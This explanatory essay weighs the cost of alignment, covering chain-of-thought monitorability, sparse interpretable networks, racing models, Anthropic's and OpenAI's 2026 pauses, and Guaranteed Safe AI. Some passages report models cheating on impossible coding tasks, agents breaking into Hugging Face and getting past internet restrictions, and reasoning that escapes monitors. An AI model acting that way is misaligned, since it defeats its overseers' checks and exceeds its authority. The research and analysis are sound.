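Other studies have nevertheless found the same trade-off. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including work by Li and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, who found that reasoning training damages safety in text models and in models that also handle images. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that shorter reasoning in the safety data balances safety and ability better. This is hard to reconcile with the poor result of DirectRefusal, whose thoughts were the shortest possible. Perhaps a short thought does little harm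 if it responds to the question, and the harm comes from repeating the same thought 1,000 times.

The remedies work on either the data or the training. One group built a set of examples meant to activate safety knowledge that the model already has. Another froze the weights that matter most for reasoning, so that safety training could change only the rest. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes three steps:

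1. Developers train the model to include safety considerations in its reasoning.
2. They select training questions of moderate difficulty.
3. They apply reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically.

The proposal aims to make the model safer without any loss of general ability. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if performance stays the same or rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* covers an earlier remedy of the same type, which concentrates on hard examples, and reports that it also left a slight loss.

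### Keeping the reasoning readable

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a second model, the monitor, can read that text and flag signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

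The tests need cases where the right verdict is known. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task, so it must have cheated if its program passes the checks, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of such cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

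To test how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. When a large model thinking briefly and a smaller model thinking at length performed equally well, the smaller one was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation per word, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text, while the smaller model writes down more steps to reach the same answers.

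A developer can therefore make a model easier to monitor by using more computation. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per word and thinks for 200 words, or 2,000 units. A smaller model that uses 2 units per word might need 2,000 words, or 4,000 units, to do as well. That doubles the computation and gives the monitor ten times as much to read. But the same 4,000 units would let the large model think for 400 words, which would make it more capable. OpenAI calls both the extra computation and the lost capability a "monitorability tax." It described the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

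OpenAI's comparison doesn't count the extra time customers wait for an answer. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. It also measured ability on tasks similar to those used in training, so the exchange rate might be worse on unfamiliar work.

The trade also works only for a developer who would otherwise run a large model at low effort. If a company runs its largest model at the highest effort on the hardest problems, presumably no smaller model can match it by thinking longer. The tax would be higher for the most capable systems, which are the ones Christiano measures competitiveness against.

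A cheaper way to get more readable reasoning is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it just did. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that this helped the monitor, especially when the model had thought only briefly. The developer asks these questions only when something needs a closer look, so the tax applies to only a few answers, as in the example of treating one action in a thousand.

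In 2025 OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability, but it warned that much larger runs might. In September 2026 it reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its earlier models.

Developers may be able to recover some of the readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages the chain of thought to keep information about the final output, without specifying in advance which behaviour a monitor will look for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it improved the prediction of safety-related behaviour in ordinary models on three benchmarks. If a model keeps its other abilities through this training, the developer would not have to switch to a smaller one, and the monitorability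 tax might be little more than some additional training.

### Networks built to be interpretable

The methods discussed so far add something to the most capable model available. Safety by design instead means choosing an AI's architecture so that it has a safety property from the start. OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers is an example whose competitive disadvantage has been measured.

In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost every weight is in use, and each neuron connects to a great many others. Single neurons respond to unrelated things, and the network's calculations are hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They started with a dense network. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part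 of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually raising the number of zeros over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called the circuit, that could still do the task when they held everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model failed at the task.

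The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. In a later layer, an attention head, which moves information from one place in the text to another, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text. The copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

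Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would misjudge the nesting in very long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At that ratio, training a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take between 364,000 and 3.6 million petaflop/s-days. Some of this computation is wasted because the training procedure calculates an update for every weight and then sets nearly all the weights back to zero. Gao and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement, but they thought fundamental constraints made it unlikely that sparse models would ever be nearly as efficient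 as dense ones. They concluded that building a leading model this way would be infeasible.

Sutton's lesson counts only partly against this design. Sparsity builds no human knowledge of Python or anything else into the network, so the design is as general as any other architecture, but it uses computation very inefficiently.

Sparse models are also hard to keep interpretable as they grow. For a fixed number of weights, a sparser model is easier to understand but less capable. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights. Examining each of three circuits by hand also took about a day of a researcher's work, although they had picked those circuits because they looked simple. They thought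 that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need AI to understand them.

Gao and colleagues suggest, more practically, keeping the dense model and using a sparse one to explain it. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal signals into the other's at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark, as expected if the two models work similarly. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

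If bridges work at scale, customers would use the dense model at its normal cost, and the developer would pay once to train the sparse counterpart. Gao and colleagues proposed reducing this expense by training the sparse model only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception. Such a method might be competitive in Christiano's sense, but the results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

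*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports tests on Gao and colleagues' coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. This increases the known benefit of sparsity but does not make sparse models more competitive with dense ones.

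### Whether the tax can be negative

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued in early 2025 in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* that alignment already gives developers a competitive advantage. Its main evidence is that nearly all leading developers use RLHF, which began as an alignment technique, because they can't compete without it. It compared alignment to clean energy, which people once bought on principle and many now buy because it is cheap. After decades of investment, the cost of solar power has fallen from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30.

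The measurements of RLHF support this to an extent, since the large models did better on most tests after training and people strongly preferred their answers. But those studies compared the trained models with raw ones, which are too weak an unaligned benchmark. Even a developer indifferent to alignment would use RLHF to make its model helpful, because customers want a helpful product. The fair comparison is between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues found that the second kind was still very helpful and much less harmful, though they warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm produces answers that don't meet the user's needs. Huang and colleagues used the right form of comparison, testing each reasoning model before and after safety training, and performance fell in all six cases.

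Whether RLHF's gain is a negative tax depends on the definition of alignment. In Christiano's narrow sense, training an AI to follow instructions is alignment, so the gain is a negative tax. It is also a success for his strategy, because RLHF proved so useful that even careless developers adopted it. Training models to refuse harmful requests, which protects other people, is a separate matter, and it has made reasoning models somewhat less capable.

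AE Studio also listed ten recent results in which alignment techniques improved performance. Some fit the claim well. Shepherd, for example, is a model with 7 billion parameters that criticises other models' answers, and people and GPT-4 preferred its criticism to that of much larger models. Finding mistakes in an AI's work is useful to both customers and overseers. But several of the others are ways to make models better at mathematics or planning, such as marking each step of a solution as right or wrong, or having a model generate many answers and recombine the best ones. Ren and colleagues would count these as capability research. Another of the ten, Lin and colleagues' averaging of weights, makes a positive tax smaller but not negative.

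The company's policy proposals are in tension with its claim. It wanted governments to offer computing credits, grants and preferential contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods, but firms wouldn't need to be paid to adopt methods that already made them more competitive. Subsidies make more sense for methods that are expensive now but might become cheap, as solar panels did, and this is probably the more defensible version of the argument. A reader asked whether governments could tell alignment research from relabelled capability research, and the list of ten examples suggests that this would be difficult.

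### From today's models to more capable ones

All of these figures measure the cost of making current models behave better on tests that people know how to write. Aligning an AI much more capable than its overseers may cost far more. Askell and colleagues noted that the low cost of a prompt doesn't show that more intensive methods will also cost little. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. AE Studio wrote in a footnote that methods like its ten examples are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent AI.

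The main reason for caution about these measurements is that RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A contractor can judge a summary of a short article, but not the particle accelerator in Christiano's example. For tasks like that, developers would need something like debate or amplification on top of RLHF, and the measurements don't include the overhead of either. Even the overhead Christiano aims for with amplification, about 10%, is several times InstructGPT's share.

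The tests also cannot detect a model that has learned a wrong goal but behaves well for now. If such models become common among more capable systems, the figures so far will have measured the overhead of making models behave well in tests, and the overhead of giving them the right goal could be much higher.

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for working on current models anyway. Researchers find out quickly what works, and RLHF is a component of several proposals for aligning superhuman AI, including amplification and debate, so its cost is at least part of the total cost of alignment. Askell and colleagues similarly thought that an aligned baseline at today's level of ability was the best starting point for studying stronger systems. These are good reasons to measure the cost now, but they don't make the total any easier to predict.

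The measurements so far show no steady trend. In 2022 the alignment tax seemed to be disappearing as models grew, and a developer could reasonably have expected it to reach zero. Then developers began to train models to reason. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, that training made the model far more harmful, and attempts to repair this removed some or all of the ability it had gained. Christiano called for scalable methods so that such repairs would be unnecessary.

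## How much cost a developer can bear in a race

Measured alignment taxes run from under 2% of training computation for InstructGPT to a factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse networks. How much that range matters depends on whether developers will refuse a large handicap for safety, which is the economic premise of the competitiveness requirement. In 2026 several developers accepted some handicap, giving the premise its first real test.

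### Why one careful developer is not enough

Christiano argued in February 2017 that a single developer can't use an uncompetitive method if others don't. Suppose a safety method doubles the cost of an AI that designs drugs. A firm that adopts it has to charge more or deliver less, so its customers and investors gradually move to firms that skip the method. Most drugs then come from the other firms' AI, and the careful firm's safe AI doesn't protect anyone from those systems. Christiano wrote that, by default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from people who would welcome an unaligned AI.

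Governments could in principle prevent this by requiring developers to spend enough on alignment, or by restricting which kinds of AI they may deploy. Christiano called enforcing such rules within one country a huge headache and thought enforcing them between countries would be even harder, because a country that handicaps its own AI industry risks being overtaken by a less prudent one.

Safety rules are easier to enforce when following them costs little. If safety adds 1% to a firm's costs, cheating gains it very little, and inspectors can miss a few cheats without much harm. Christiano warned in 2016 that if safety raises costs tenfold, a few cheats could overtake everyone else. He thought humanity would probably get through such a situation, but with a significant risk of trouble. He expected the risk to be higher if AI improved surprisingly fast, politics were tense, or many separate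 groups were developing AI.

### Copying what an unaligned AI does

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asked how much of the future people would keep if alignment put them at no competitive disadvantage. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people should then expect about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the hundred parties should expect an equal share of 1%.

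The argument works only if a human group can do something equivalent to whatever the AI does and gain about as much influence from it. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. He added that the influence must be flexible. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need to be able to decide later how to use it.

Many strategies are easy to copy. If an unaligned AI makes money by running factories, an aligned AI can also run factories and pay the profits to its owners. Building a smarter AI is different. If every very smart AI turned out to want a universe full of paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for somebody who likes paperclips. Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and thought this the most important, so the argument needs aligned AI that is about as good as unaligned AI. If aligned AI costs ten times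 as much, each human group gets a tenth of the AI that its rival gets for the same money.

Several of the other failures would remain even if alignment cost nothing. A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, and the majority couldn't copy that threat. People also spend most of what they have on living their lives. If they put a tenth of their resources into influencing the long-run future, and an AI with 1% of all resources put in everything it had, the AI would have about 9% of the influence.

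Wei Dai thought that alignment itself might be a hidden disadvantage. An AI that follows its owner's wishes will also follow the mistaken ones, and people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to want their AI to copy it. Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind, such as gaining influence to use later, and that the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having.

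Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to reason with. He also pointed out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it.

On this picture, a small one-off cost does little harm. If people lost a tenth of their resources to alignment once, they would end up with 98.9% of the influence instead of 99%. A cost that slows their growth every year is worse, because it compounds. And if whoever builds powerful AI first gains control of everything, even a small cost could determine who gets there first.

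### A model of a race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

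A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its AI would still avoid disaster 90% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting their safety until it reaches 0.5. There, a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team gains by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%,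 and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been with complete safety.

For *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *seε*/*μ* on average. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, an average loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

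The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to complete safety, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to 1. For example, if its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, it chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make the attempt worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team doesn't try.

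The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

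Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and the race is always at least as safe when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the relative importance of skill (*μ*) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

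Armstrong and colleagues did not include an alignment tax, but it is easy to add. With the score *c* − *s*, a completely safe team gives up one unit of capability. If a better method halved that loss, the score would be *c* − *s*/2, which gives the same race as doubling *μ*. The last row of the table therefore also shows the risks in the first row after the tax halves. If nobody knows any capability, the risk disappears while the tax is still substantial. If capabilities are public, the risk only falls from 67% to 42%, and the tax would have to shrink to a fiftieth of its original size to bring the risk down to about 2%.

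Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies can now test each other's released models within days, though not the unreleased ones, so the case where every team knows all teams' capabilities is probably closer to reality. In that case, the leader's level of safety depends directly on the size of its lead.

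The model is very simple, and its percentages are not forecasts. Each team makes one choice, there is one winner, and safety always works as well as the team intended. Real developers release one AI system after another, and they can change course after an accident or a new law. Still, the model supports Christiano's claim that a race is more dangerous when safety puts a developer at a large competitive disadvantage, but not his demand that this disadvantage shrink towards zero. How much of a disadvantage a team can accept for safety depends on its lead and on how much it minds losing.

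### Converting cost into time

Leads are usually given in months and taxes as a share of computation, so comparing them requires a conversion. Suppose the computation used to train leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a safety method multiplies the computation a developer needs by *k*. The developer then has to wait ln *k* / ln *g* years for growth to supply *k* times as much computation (ln is the natural logarithm). Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training computation grows about fivefold a year.

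| Extra training computation | Factor *k* | Delay at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, slightly more than InstructGPT's training added | 1.02 | 4.5 days |
| 10%, Christiano's aim for iterated amplification | 1.1 | 3 weeks |
| Twice as much | 2 | 5 months |
| Ten times as much | 10 | 1.4 years |
| 100 times, the low estimate for weight-sparse networks | 100 | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times, the high estimate | 1,000 | 4.3 years |

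Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in November 2026 that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If training computation grows fivefold a year, a three-month lead equals a factor of about 1.5 in computation, a six-month lead about 2.2, and a one-year lead 5. A US developer three months ahead of its nearest rival could therefore add 10% to its training computation without losing its place, but doubling it would put the developer behind, and no current lead would cover a tenfold increase.

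Scott Alexander used a similar comparison to defend safety laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He thought the US had about ten times as much total computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. The formula gives 1.4 years. He then estimated the cost of the bills under discussion, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. Two non-profits that run such tests had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Even if a large company had to spend $25 million, that would be about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1%. He allowed another 1% for future rules, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8.

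Alexander cited an estimate that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage from ten times to about two times. That fivefold drop equals a year of growth, while 2% equals less than a week.

But his figure covers testing and disclosure, not the cost of making a powerful AI aligned. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* also objected that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in the blog's view it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. If new rules made each model a month late, the delay would be nearly seven times what the 2% figure suggests. The legal department also prevents expensive mistakes, and presumably Facebook thinks that is worth the slowdown.

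The conversion leaves out several other things:

- **Running costs.** A method that doubles the computation for each answer may not delay training at all, but it raises the price of every sale.
- **Money.** A developer can pay a small tax by buying more chips instead of waiting. On Alexander's figures, 2% of a training run is $0.5–1.5 billion, which the largest companies can find. Ten times the cost of the run would be at least $250 billion.
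- **Changes in growth.** If training computation only doubled each year, a tenfold tax would take 3.3 years to absorb instead of 1.4.
- **Better algorithms.** Anthropic has used the illustration of computation and efficiency each improving threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in all. At that rate a tenfold tax costs about one year.
- **What a lead is worth.** If AI begins to improve itself, a month may matter far more than it does now. One of the blog's readers argued the opposite, that a rival who starts a few months later but improves faster would overtake the leader anyway.

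A developer that always needs twice as much computation stays about five months behind where it would have been. If it instead waits two months before starting each new model, and can't use the time for anything else, it falls another two months behind with every generation.

### Anthropic's condition about its lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued, much as Christiano does, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer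 would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new commitments concern "highly capable" models, which the policy originally defined as able to compress two years of the AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024 into one. They cover three situations:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has "a significant lead".
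2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
3. A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has not said how many months count as significant. The policy contains no promise to delay if Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival with weak protections, although the race model predicts the most danger in a close race with a careless rival. The third commitment turns the competitiveness requirement into company policy, since Anthropic promises to make the effort only when the cost is comparable.

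According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old commitment also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. Alignment taxes could create the same incentive elsewhere. The more a developer stands to lose from a bad test result, the less outsiders can rely on its own tests.

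The post *responsible scaling policy v3*, published by a leading advocate of the new version on the day of the change, predicted that some people would be upset. It acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally, but said the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

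Anthropic softened the change slightly in April by adding that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps both this addition and the condition about a lead. Anthropic had also held back a model called Mythos from February to June, though no rule required it to. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

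### Pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI paused training after accidents. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

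The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

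These decisions slowed OpenAI down, but they are weak evidence that developers will give up time or money for alignment that customers can't see. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and one that attacks other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits. A harder test would be whether a developer makes similar decisions about a model that sells well, behaves well in use and gives only an uncertain reason to worry.

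On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on developers to slow down so that safety could keep up. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that other leaders of large AI companies had joined the call. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once and Elon Musk supported the idea, but President Trump was sceptical.

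In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict its training data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for some of the delay.

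Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for research on future models during the first 14 days after training, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60 to 90 day waiting period, which a regulator could extend, on every leading developer. He compared it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor because it would slow AI that helps build its own successors and give people time to study each model.

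OpenAI responded within hours. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes OpenAI's proposal for an adjustable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could move to the next level only after showing that it had reliable protections for the risks there, and the first check would be whether people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it. But it didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei wanted government agencies with the power to block releases.

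Both companies said, in effect, that they couldn't go much further alone. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. OpenAI's researchers wanted common rules across the industry, since otherwise careful companies would lose to those that ignore the risks. Christiano made the same argument about AI developers in 2017. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

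Their critics suspect other motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules written around the largest developers would let them keep everyone else out. He also objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok was less suspicious, because he thought regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in the open. Slowing down may also suit the developers financially, since each new model costs more than the last.

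### Large costs or brief ones

Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date and it decides when its work is good enough. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Because false statements to investors carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepted that something had been delayed. Anthropic still released new models in September and on 9 November, but has now paused the general release of further frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

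The length of each delay can be turned into the extra training computation that would cost a developer the same amount of time, again at fivefold growth:

| Delay | Length | Equivalent extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | 6% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, November | At least six weeks | 20% |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60–90 days | 30–49% |
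| Anthropic's hold on Mythos, February to June | About four months | 71% |

These figures are upper limits, because a company can do other useful work while it waits. This is especially true of Mythos, since a company can hold back a model's release and still use the model in its own research.

Developers in close competition have therefore accepted delays equivalent to a tax of perhaps 5% to 70%, much more than Christiano's strict standard would permit. None of the 2026 delays caused a performance loss that customers would notice every day, which is the kind of tax Leike worried might be prohibitive at 10%. Investors did not obviously object either. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the November essay, though they also joined a stock index that day, which obliges some funds to buy them.

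However, all these costs were temporary, and the developers chose when each would end. None of them has adopted a method that permanently makes its best model much more expensive to run or much less capable. Their rivals didn't stop, and Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's finding that Anthropic itself was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

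If a law required every US developer to observe the same waiting period, none would lose ground to the others, and the lead that mattered would be the 6 to 12 months over China instead of the few months between American companies. The largest alignment tax they could bear without falling behind would rise from a factor of about 1.5 to somewhere between 2.2 and 5. But the delays would use up that lead. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed every generation by its full length and a new generation came every six months, American developers would lose four to six months a year, and a 12-month lead would last two to three years unless Chinese developers waited too. Even under such a law, weight-sparse networks would be far from competitive because they need 100 times the computation.

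## Safer designs that the requirement sets aside

Gao and colleagues measured how much computation weight-sparse networks need, which shows how far these networks are from competing. Nobody has such a figure for most other safer designs. Christiano's standard, applied strictly, would rule out many of them anyway, because they restrict how developers build an AI or what the AI may do.

Three research programmes accept restrictions on how an AI is built or what it may do. Guaranteed Safe AI lets an AI act only after a mathematical check of its behaviour. Scientist AI explains and predicts but leaves action to people. Cognitive emulation builds AI out of humanlike reasoning steps that its makers can follow. Any of them could fail the competitiveness requirement if it works with only some kinds of AI, costs too much, or is less useful than an ordinary AI.

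### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that developers of powerful AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They thought testing alone couldn't meet those standards, because it can find failures but can't rule them out. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compared this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

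Their approach adds three components to an AI:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
2. A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier looks for a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least for an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

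One example is translating software from the programming language C into Rust. A language model writes the translation. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to contain none of the security flaws on a list. The world model covers the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier finds a proof, a company can use the translation without trusting the language model.

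The company could also replace the language model with any other AI that writes programs and keep everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately left open how developers make the AI, so their approach meets the part of Christiano's requirement that most safer designs don't.

They graded each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers run from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which AI companies already use as a test, reach level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can search for a limited time and then calculate how much it has left unchecked.

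A safety proof still depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, an AI with a perfect proof will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. When *ε* is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an *ε* of at most one in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore wanted a monitor that would hand control to a simpler backup system if the model seemed inaccurate. The backup is needed because some controllers, such as that of a moving car, can't simply be switched off.

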